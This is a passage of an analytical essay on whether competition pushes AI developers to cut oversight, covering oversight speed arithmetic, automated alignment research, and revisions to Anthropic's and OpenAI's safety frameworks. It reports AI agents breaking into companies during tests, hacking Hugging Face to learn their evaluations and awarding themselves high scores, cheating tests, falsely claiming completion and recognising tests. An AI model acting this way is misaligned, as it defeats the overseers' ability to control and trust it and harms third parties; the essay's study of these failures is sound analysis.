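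Hindustan Times reports that a setup error left Anthropic's test systems, which were meant to be sealed, open to the internet, and that three copies of Claude broke into real companies during safety drills. Anthropic discovered this only by going through 141,006 test runs. Its customers had no reason to ask for that search, and a company that cared only about what its customers noticed might never have done it. Anthropic searched anyway and published the result, so customer demand is evidently not the only reason companies keep oversight.

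The two-company game can include this problem. If customers discover a cut in oversight with probability q, a company that cuts expects to lose business worth 2.5 × q. Cutting while the other company keeps its oversight stays unprofitable only if that loss is more than 2, so customers would have to discover more than 80% of cuts. If they discovered one in ten, they would have to take away business worth more than 20, four times what the company earns by getting ahead. For oversight inside a developer, q may be close to zero.

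Customer demand for human oversight is poor evidence that the oversight works. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which people chose between an algorithm and an equally accurate human adviser. When they had to accept the advice as it came, 66% chose the algorithm. Letting them adjust the advice raised that share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident, but their adjustments made the final estimates less accurate. People evidently like having a say, and a company can sell them control that doesn't improve the result.

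### How far reputation and liability reach

Defenders of the business case can reply that outsiders harmed by a company can sue, complain to regulators or tell journalists, and that the company may lose customers as a result. Self-driving cars are a good example, because most of the people they might hit are not the company's customers. Fortune (2024) reports that the authorities banned Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, after an accident in 2023, and that Cruise had to recall its cars. Its competitor Waymo went on expanding. Semafor attributes the slow rollout of Google's self-driving cars to the company's awareness of the risk to its reputation.

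Reputation can even make a company too cautious. Semafor cites a 2017 RAND report that compared releasing driverless cars once they are a little safer than human drivers with waiting until they are perfect. Early release could save hundreds of thousands of lives over three decades, more than waiting would. But reputation depends on what the public can see, and people who see a driverless car crash don't see the crashes that an earlier release would have prevented.

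Some failures inside AI developers become visible. In July 2026 agents running on an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and California later sued OpenAI over the attack. The victim was identifiable, and the attack happened within a few hours or days of its cause, unlike a flaw that an agent slips into a later model's training and that does damage two years later.

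Staff can see things that customers can't, so their pressure may matter more for internal oversight. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned in September with a public post warning that the companies were racing to build self-improving superintelligence. Hindustan Times reported that the post had more than 90 million reads. He reportedly gave up unvested shares, according to Financial Express. A developer that depends on a few skilled researchers has reason to worry about such departures. But a resignation removes a worried person from the company, and Coxon's complaint was that pressure from inside hadn't been enough.

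Liability is also limited because a company can't pay out more than it has. Suppose a month of testing costs $50 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in a thousand. It prevents $100 million of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But if the most the owners can lose is $20 billion, the testing saves them only $20 million, and they are better off without it. The victims also have to prove that the company caused the harm. Liability therefore gives a developer a good reason to prevent moderate, traceable accidents but a poor one to prevent a catastrophe.

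Developers also share part of their reputation. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that nuclear power never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. The harm from its safety failures was local, and the backlash severely held back the industry in many countries. A serious AI accident might hold back every developer in the same way, which gives all of them a reason to want their rivals to be careful. But each developer would suffer only part of the damage from its own accident, so each has some reason to leave expensive precautions to the others.

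## The view that oversight can keep up with self-improving AI

Some AI researchers, including several at the leading developers, think oversight could come to take much less time and money. AI that writes code and runs experiments for a company can also read its agents' logs, attack a new model to find its faults, and run safety experiments. If AI speeds up these tasks as much as it speeds up the company's other work, oversight might keep pace even with recursive self-improvement.

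The definition of recursive self-improvement doesn't rule out human oversight keeping up. AI systems could design and build their successors while people choose the goals of the research and decide whether to train, use or scrap each new system. People would have to oversee the systems, but not do the research themselves.

Premise 1 (speed): AI speeds up oversight work about as much as it speeds up capability work, the work of making AI more capable.

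Premise 2 is that people continue to choose what the research aims at and make the final judgement on whether a new system is safe enough.

Premise 3 (pace): Developers build more capable systems only as fast as their justified confidence in safety grows.

Conclusion: Human oversight can keep up with AI systems that build their own successors.

The view depends heavily on the pace premise. A developer that always waits until it has good reason for confidence can't outpace its own oversight, however slow that oversight is. The speed premise still matters, because if AI speeds up oversight much less than capability work, the wait will be long and the developer's rivals may not wait at all.

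### Pachocki's argument for a slower pace

Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, gives a detailed version of this view in *An Alien Mind*. The essay came out on the same day as OpenAI's figures on how much its research agents work, as Constantin (2026) noted in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*.

Based on internal results, Pachocki expects that progress could continue at its present speed into recursive self-improvement, and he worries that nobody is prepared for that. He describes AI as "grown more than designed". Developers repeat a simple optimisation step many times using enormous computing power, which produces a system so complex that researchers can explain small mechanisms inside it but not its overall behaviour. Large training runs are therefore experiments, and their results get harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

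This makes alignment difficult to verify. Pachocki separates goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to achieve the goal it was given, from value alignment, which is whether it acts on good principles when its instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. Developers can reward a model during training for following written principles, but it may still behave badly in situations the training didn't cover. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July refrained from manipulating people but violated the spirit of their training in other ways. Developers can also train a model on text that encourages good conduct and hope that the conduct generalises. Enough later training on very hard objectives can undo this, because the model learns to bend its well-meaning reasoning to suit the goal.

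Nobody has a theory that predicts how a model will generalise, so Pachocki thinks that checking alignment is arguably more important in practice than the training methods. OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, and its evaluations indicate that this method is becoming less dependable. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

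He wants developers to point automated research at alignment and monitoring and find ways to keep people in the loop. He also wants them to coordinate to slow down when they need time to build confidence in those measures. He thinks the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against hacking and other AI agents that escape control, but he adds that this mustn't become an excuse for recklessness. He wants today's voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory standards for continued development. He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on responsibly at maximum speed for much longer.

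The essay therefore supports the claim that oversight can keep up only under conditions that Pachocki thinks developers haven't yet met. He calls keeping people part of the improvement process the core challenge of automating AI research, but he doesn't specify what those people would do. He says OpenAI steers its research towards self-improvement because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier, but he denies that a great acceleration is the right choice for researchers collectively. He is describing a collective action problem that OpenAI is part of. He promises that OpenAI will unilaterally hold back further scaling if necessary, but he doesn't think that would be enough.

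People at OpenAI still choose the research direction. Pachocki believes that the company could make its models better at mathematics research, but it prioritizes automating AI and alignment research. But these people may know less about the details than before. Fortune (2026) reports that several OpenAI teams have stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems, because agents now handle much of that work. This saves time, but people who no longer see what goes wrong may find it harder to decide what to try next.

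### Handing alignment research to AI

The speed premise depends on automating alignment research, which includes developing the methods people use to test and monitor models. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* describes an early attempt by OpenAI's former Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. In 2023 they argued that people won't be able to supervise systems much smarter than themselves, and set out to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability.

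Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, still thinks something like this can work. He doesn't believe researchers are ready to align systems smarter than people, but he hopes they can solve the "much easier" problem of building a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. People have a better chance of judging a system about as capable as they are, and that system could then help align smarter ones.

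Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, argues that if AI development speeds up sharply, human researchers can't do all the thinking that alignment requires. Transformer's figures imply that only about 600 people were working full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith judges that automating the research safely has a real chance of success but could fail in many ways. He would start with experimental work, because experiments are easier to check than theories, and use what researchers learn to make progress on the conceptual questions. In *AI for AI safety*, he argues more generally for directing the labour of the most capable AI systems towards safety.

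Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, agrees that current AI is best suited to experiments. But he counts designing the benchmarks as conceptual work, although researchers usually do this together with the experiments. An agent can find the training method that raises an honesty score the most, but someone still has to decide whether the score measures honesty, and AI may be much slower to take over that part.

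*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how the handover might work before criticising it. Researchers build an agent that can do experimental alignment work and confirm that it isn't scheming, which means secretly pursuing its own goal. Copies of this agent then work with people to gather evidence about the next, slightly more capable agent and estimate the probability that the new agent is scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the new agent joins the workforce and helps assess its own successor. People do a smaller share of the research each time. The plan works best if each increase in capability is small, so a sudden jump could break it even if every earlier assessment had been correct.

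Leike's optimism rests partly on his finding that each new generation of models is better aligned than the last. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports the same trend, but argues that the improvement is too slow for the higher stakes of more capable models. Leike conceded in January that researchers were still working "on easy mode", because the models weren't really superhuman yet. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher whom Transformer interviewed, thinks a chatbot's good behaviour is very little evidence of how a much more capable system that works independently would behave.

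### How much faster each kind of work gets

A simple formula shows what the speed premise requires. Suppose a task takes one unit of time when people do all of it. People must still do a share h of it, and AI does the rest s times as fast. The people's part takes h and the AI's part takes (1 − h)/s, so the whole task gets faster by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Under Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to work out how much a program gains from faster hardware, the part of a task that isn't sped up limits the overall gain. For illustration, suppose that people must do 20% of oversight work but only 5% of capability work, and that AI does the rest ten times as fast as people. Oversight then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the time it took before, so it is about 3.6 times as fast. Capability work takes 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145 of the time it took before, so it is about 6.9 times as fast.

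| AI's speed at its share of the work | Speed-up of oversight (h = 0.2) | Speed-up of capability work (h = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times a person's | 3.6 | 6.9 |
| 100 times a person's | 4.8 | 16.8 |
| No limit | 5 | 20 |

After a year at s = 10, capability work would have made nearly seven years of progress at the old pace, and oversight less than four. Better AI widens the gap, because the speed-up can never exceed 1/h, and that limit is lower for oversight. Giving the oversight team more computing power can't close the gap, because even instant AI would speed up its work only fivefold, less than the 6.9-fold speed-up in capability work.

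A little over three times as many reviewers would raise the speed-up of oversight to 6.9, if they could divide their work perfectly. AI could also take over more of the human share, h. Cutting h from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the speed-up to 5.3, and cutting it to 0.05 closes the gap. But this helps only if AI does the additional work well, since a company can also lower h by dropping a fifth of its checks.

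The remaining option is to slow capability research to the speed of oversight, as the pace premise requires. In the example, capability research would have to run at about half its possible speed, or about three quarters if h for oversight fell to 0.1.

These shares are made up, but people probably do have to contribute more to oversight than to capability research. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can verify success and agree on it, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Capability researchers train a model, measure it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can't safely give a dangerous model the chance to do serious harm and see whether it does, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the results imply. A reader replying to *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds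 that developers can ultimately measure capability by revenue, whereas alignment depends on human judgement that may be faulty.

On the other hand, capability work has delays too. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's remark that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and more limited by computing power. Suppose 40% of the time in capability work is spent waiting for experiments that AI can't speed up. The work then takes 0.05 + 0.4 + 0.055 = 0.505 of its former time, and the speed-up falls from 6.9 to about 2. Such delays probably help explain why METR found that progress at Anthropic had sped up far less than the productivity gains its staff reported. Oversight that didn't have to wait would then be faster than capability work. But safety researchers also run experiments,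 and nobody has published measurements of h for either kind of work, so the speed premise remains unproven.

### Checking the AI that does the checking

If AI does most of the checking, someone has to check that AI as well. If people did all of that, they would be back to their original workload, and a second AI would also need checking. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it.

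One reason is that training teaches agents to produce work that human reviewers approve of. This improves the work where reviewers judge well, but where their judgement is systematically wrong, it also teaches agents to make the mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents may also make errors that no person would. Bowkis and colleagues imagine one that gives a test for scheming a file name containing the word "scheming", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. In spring 2026 some mistakes were still crude. Given impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29% of samples to have finished. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to become harder to catch as tasks become harder to verify.

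A further problem can arise even if every study is correct. Suppose the probability that a new agent is scheming was 20% before ten studies all suggested that it isn't, and each study was twice as likely to give a reassuring result if the agent was honest as if it was scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds of scheming halve ten times, and the probability falls to about 1 in 4,000. But if all ten rest on one shared assumption, they may provide no more evidence than a single study, which would leave the probability at 1 in 9. Agents that share training data and weights (the numbers inside a model that training sets) may produce studies that are dependent in ways nobody notices.

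Human science also goes wrong. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments and then Einstein's theory of relativity ended the belief. Physicists were able to correct this mistake through further experiments, but a developer that wrongly concludes that a powerful system is safe may not get that chance. In that case people would still make the final judgement, as the direction premise requires, but from misleading evidence.

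Defenders can reply that researchers can measure how well the checking works. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team hide errors in a body of research while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. Agents could also condense a large amount of research into a few informative results that people have time to examine, or break a hard judgement into easier ones. Several forms of scalable oversight, which is meant to let weaker overseers supervise more capable systems, are based on breaking judgements down in this way. According to Bowkis and colleagues, though, existing methods can't yet combine pieces of evidence that depend on one another.

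Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the paper, doesn't think the problem is hopeless. In August 2026 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about advanced AI and expects that today's institutions can't align superhuman AI. Irving signalled strong disagreement (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript*). The paper's criticism is probably most serious for the overall verdict on a new system. It matters less for routine work such as reading logs, where a person can confirm many of the problems an AI finds.

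### Christiano's Hinton Lectures

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, three public talks about the risk that people lose control of AI, in Toronto in November 2026. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that made chatbots practical, and he sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. His first lecture is directly relevant to whether AI can be a trustworthy overseer.

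Developers train agents by having them attempt a task many times, grading each attempt with a scoring system, and strengthening whatever led to a high score. If cheating gets a high score, training strengthens cheating. Developers can penalise the cheating they notice, but an agent can then learn to cheat in ways the scoring system doesn't detect. Rob Wiblin, who introduced the lectures on the podcast that republished them, summarises Christiano as arguing that penalties sometimes teach models to cheat more cleverly and that nobody can yet count on any of the available fixes. In his own opening, Christiano calls the fixes "promising but partial" and warns that developers may need to slow down or stop.

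His main example is the Hugging Face incident, and El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) reports his account of it. OpenAI's agents found in testing that cheating was the fastest way to complete their tasks, and that they would be penalised if the evaluators noticed. They went onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face to learn how OpenAI was evaluating them. Within a week they controlled parts of OpenAI's internal systems and were giving themselves high scores. Christiano asks what would happen if systems as capable as those he expects in 2028 failed in the same way. They might see people as the main obstacle and prefer that fewer people were paying attention.

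This threatens the speed premise, because an AI reviewer learns in a similar way. If it gets high scores for reports that please its supervisors, it may learn to please them. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reports that Christiano expects people soon to find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow, and then to have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI.

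One possible reply is that partial fixes may be enough in combination. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's view that repairing faulty scoring systems will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. Three independent approaches, each with a 40% chance, would give a 78% chance that at least one works. But they probably aren't independent, since an AI that learned to deceive its evaluators could make them all fail.

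An incident like the one in July also need not grow into a takeover. thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, points out that an AI might collect its reward and stop seeking more control, or that people might notice in time. Christiano, like Leike, hopes that AI systems will solve alignment while improving themselves. This depends on people being able to trust those systems before alignment is solved.

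Christiano acknowledges that his probabilities are personal judgements, so the direction in which they have changed is more informative than the exact figures. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within a year and 15% within three. In November he compared the chance of a takeover to a coin flip if the industry developed AI as fast as it could, though he expects slower development. He had also raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress would keep accelerating, from 50% to about two thirds, partly because of AI's rapid progress in mathematics.

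### Whether developers would wait

Christiano and Pachocki agree that development should slow down, so it matters whether a company would really wait until it was confident. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. The company used the time to tighten security and run more safety tests. The pause was expensive, and it shows that a leading developer can stop for a specific danger.

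But Astra recognised about half the time that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in the tests was weaker evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. Pachocki considers Astra significantly better aligned than its predecessor, and he may be right. But that isn't enough to establish the pace premise, because a model can be safer than the last one and still too dangerous to release.

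Christiano warns that waiting also carries a risk. If a company delays using a very powerful system for safety reasons, someone may steal the system or the methods for building it. The company would then face a competitor with the same AI and perhaps less interest in oversight. A developer that intends to pause therefore has to secure its systems long before it needs to stop.

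## What AI companies have done to their safety commitments under competition

Several AI developers have made written commitments about what they will do before building or releasing a dangerous model, and some have since changed those commitments or failed to meet them. A company may drop a safeguard for reasons other than competition, such as that it doesn't work, that nobody knows how to build it, or that it costs more than the owners would pay even without rivals. To support the view that competition pushes out oversight, a change must reduce oversight and be a response to what rivals did or might do.

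The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which in 2023 started the practice of AI companies publishing safety frameworks. On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with a rewritten version 3.0 and gave competition as the main reason.

### What Anthropic had promised

Under the old policy, if a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. It defined the third level, ASL-3, in detail and put it into effect in May 2025. ASL-3 includes filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic left the higher levels largely undefined, intending to define them once it knew what more capable models could do.

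In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the 3.0 rewrite, Anthropic publicly committed "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, that this implied a pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time.

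The promise had an exception in a footnote. In the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI would help to stop it. The second version, released in October 2024, 16 months before version 3.0, made the exception much wider. If a rival passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own and would press the US government to regulate.

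Few people seem to have noticed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noting that Anthropic could always revise the policy. He concedes that it was easy to think the company was, in his words, "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund add that Anthropic didn't correct that impression.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Several of the company's earlier promises are now in the second group.

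| Old policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards can't keep risk acceptable | Dropped as a general promise |
| ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological misuse | Kept, whatever competitors do |
| Security against theft of model weights by hostile states | Now a recommendation to the industry |
| A written case that the risks of automated AI research are acceptable | Now a recommendation to the industry, in a similar form |
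| Safeguards set out for two capability levels ahead | Set out for the next level only |
| An officer responsible for the policy, and anonymous reporting of violations | Kept |
| No equivalent | Regular reports on overall risk, and a public list of dated safety goals |

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no competitor is close, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its significant lead. If every competitor with a highly capable model has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Neither promise covers a close race against at least one competitor without strong safety measures, which is when a company in the two-company game does better by cutting oversight and when a promise to wait would matter most.

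Anthropic has also changed its starting point. Under the old policy, it began with strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors had weaker ones. Under the new one, as Williams and Freund point out, it begins with weaker safeguards and raises them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. If every developer followed the old rule, all would keep strong safeguards, but under the new rule all might keep weak ones, each waiting for evidence that the others had strengthened theirs.

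Some of the additions are substantial. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report covering its public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. If it decides to go ahead partly because competitors' systems are already dangerous, the report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. Anthropic must also make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if doing so would cost the two companies about the same. This puts the race to the top into writing, but Anthropic doesn't promise to delay a model to catch up.

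### Whether competition was the reason

Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Although Anthropic says "this situation has not yet arisen", it changed its promise because it expected that a rival might overtake it during a pause. Competition can therefore weaken a commitment before any company has cut corners on safety.

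Another explanation is that the commitments were hard to carry out, and much of the evidence for this comes from Anthropic. In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models exist before they finish. Some of the safeguards may be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

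The old rules may also have discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had passed a threshold could oblige Anthropic to build very expensive safeguards or stop. The next threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and passing it would have required a written case that the risks were under control. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't do this. But it acknowledged that the ability was becoming harder to rule out, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one.

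Anthropic appears to have changed its standard just as its model reached it, but in February it probably gave up the obligation more than the work. It had also promised a report on the risk of sabotage by every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 on the day of that judgement. Such a report covers some of the same ground as the written case.

However, infeasibility alone can't explain the loss of the pause, because the old policy required Anthropic to stop if it lacked the necessary security, even if that security was impossible to build. A developer with no competitors could have waited for the national security agencies to help, but Anthropic expected to be overtaken. The pause was likely to be long because the security was infeasible, and competition made that unacceptable. Investors may have made it unacceptable too, since a company with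 large bills for staff and computing power might refuse to stop for years even without a close rival. Competition is also a more flattering reason to give than financial pressure. Still, Anthropic's argument that it would lose its influence makes no sense without rivals, so competition was probably a necessary part of the cause. Competition explains much less about the vaguer tiers and redefined thresholds, which follow from the difficulty of measuring what models can do.

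### How much the change cost

Williams and Freund reacted badly to version 3.0 at first but became more positive as they studied it. They reason that if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, it could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. Using the escape clause would have tempted it to argue that it was adding little risk. They prefer the third option, which they consider the honest one, and note that no existing safeguard got weaker.

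Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risk, because publishing a report that admits the risk won't cause the scandal that breaking a promise to pause would have caused. Other developers copied Anthropic's framework, and they may now copy its retreat from that promise without adding the reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals and judges its own progress. If it believes that only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Williams and Freund think it should campaign for regulation harder than it has.

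In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its promises, but argues that people had relied on them. He thinks the change makes it harder for developers and governments to trust one another's commitments. In a second post, he calls version 3.0 of the policy a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, since the company can change it at any time.

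Williams and Freund were less worried than others, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If they were right, version 3.0 removed less protection than the headlines suggested. But this is bad news for voluntary promises in general, because informed observers already doubted the strongest promise in the industry, which came from the developer best known for caution.

Anthropic has followed through on some of the new goals. It launched its planned security research projects by April 2026. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company also built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. The goal was for the system to match or beat the results of Anthropic's bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic judged that it had met this goal in October, nearly three months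 early. The company made that judgment itself, but a dated goal with a stated comparison is easier for others to check than the undefined fourth level was.

### The later versions

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.1, from April, clarified that the company can still pause whenever it sees fit. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases that its two promises don't cover. This is weaker than the old commitment because Anthropic can consider a pause and decide against it. Version 3.2 strengthened the checks on management by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of the Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

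Version 3.4 also reduced some internal scrutiny. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance could read the complete Risk Reports. Anthropic now promises the complete text to at least 200 employees, and others with clearance receive a minimally redacted version. Two hundred is less than 4% of its 5,300 employees. Anthropic attributes the change to its growth and the sensitivity of some information. That sensitivity may well come partly from the need to keep secrets from competitors, but the company doesn't say so.

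The revisions matter most for the threshold on automated research. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a major reason. Doubling means making two years of baseline progress in one. In the company's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a doubled year must bring about the same.

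In July, Anthropic changed the threshold to require that faster progress show in the overall pace. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI tools, and the tools keep it at the usual rate. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the threshold isn't met. Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch the beginning of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and in this case progress might continue as before. That reason is sensible, but the change also made the threshold harder to meet, a week before the date at which the August Risk Report assessed the models.

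The August result was close. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from the figures in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

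Then, on 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A company that had redefined the threshold only to avoid meeting it would be very unlikely to announce this nine days before its shares began trading.

The announcement shows what version 3.0 changed. The old policy's highest research threshold also referred to a doubling of progress, though Anthropic measured it differently. If Anthropic had passed that threshold without the required safeguards, it would have had to pause or use the escape clause. Passing the new threshold commits Anthropic to security research, systematic alignment tests, logs of all critical development work, and AI that searches those logs for problems, with outside review of the AI's findings. These measures may do more for oversight than a short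 pause would, but the policy no longer requires Anthropic to stop if they aren't ready.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to make its safeguards depend partly on what competitors do. If another developer builds or releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

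The reasoning is strongest for misuse. If criminals can already get a dangerous recipe from a rival's unprotected model, a filter on OpenAI's model protects fewer people than before. But small increases in risk add up. If a rival's model enables 100 attacks a year and OpenAI's change adds 3, OpenAI can call the increase small, and so can each company that later does the same. Ten such changes would bring the total to 130 attacks a year, even though each added only 3.

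The reasoning hardly works for accidents caused by a company's own agents. A rival's careless agent does not make OpenAI's agents any less likely to break into a computer or damage a later model's training. The harms add up, so a rival's carelessness is, if anything, a reason for more care. The clause is therefore a poor justification for doing less to oversee automated research.

The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected competitive pressure, since it has no other purpose, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI lowered a safeguard. OpenAI promised to announce any such change, so use of the clause should be easier to detect than a quiet cut in testing.

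### Shorter tests and late documents

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. One person who tested GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months, while some testers of the model o3 had less than a week. The newspaper's eight sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead. They also complained that OpenAI often tested earlier versions of a model instead of the one it released. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

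Both accounts could be true. A team that automates its tests can do in three days what used to take three weeks, so a shorter testing period doesn't prove that the team checked less. But some faults take people time to find. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing, and a tester with a week wouldn't have found them. Competition is a plausible cause of the shorter testing, though the insiders who cited it were anonymous. There is also no public record of what each test covered, so outsiders can't tell how much time companies saved by automating and how much by checking less.

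Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's testing and risks. It published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller report after that. Google had called the release experimental and maintained that it had tested the model. In August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking the promises it had made at the Seoul summit. Publishing the model card late was a breach of transparency, but it doesn't show that Google tested the model late. Competition probably encouraged Google to release the model early, but it doesn't explain why a document of a few pages took three more weeks.

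A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it, so a gap like Google's would now be a legal problem. The law doesn't require them to state how long they tested the model. Published reports on released models also reveal little about what happens before release. In September 2026 Google disclosed that its Gemini AI had broken into three companies during a security test in May. Google made the disclosure after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, so outsiders learned of the failure about four months late, and perhaps only because a journalist asked.

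### Companies that stopped

Some developers have also delayed work for safety reasons. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed the release of a model with downloadable weights to run more safety tests, then released it in August. This caution was sensible, since a company can't recall weights that people have copied. In 2026 OpenAI also paused training over Astra's hacking ability. On 28 September, KTVU reports, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

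These pauses contradict the claim that a developer in a race never stops. They also fit the business case for oversight better than a general commitment to caution. The two in 2026 responded to specific dangers and came in the year of the Hugging Face break-in, when OpenAI had attracted intense public attention. A company that had just suffered an embarrassing failure would have reason to avoid another, even if it cared only about its customers. None of the pauses shows what OpenAI would do if a danger were still uncertain and a rival were about to release a similar model.

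Anthropic is a better test because no incident prompted its delay. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's view that six weeks is substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

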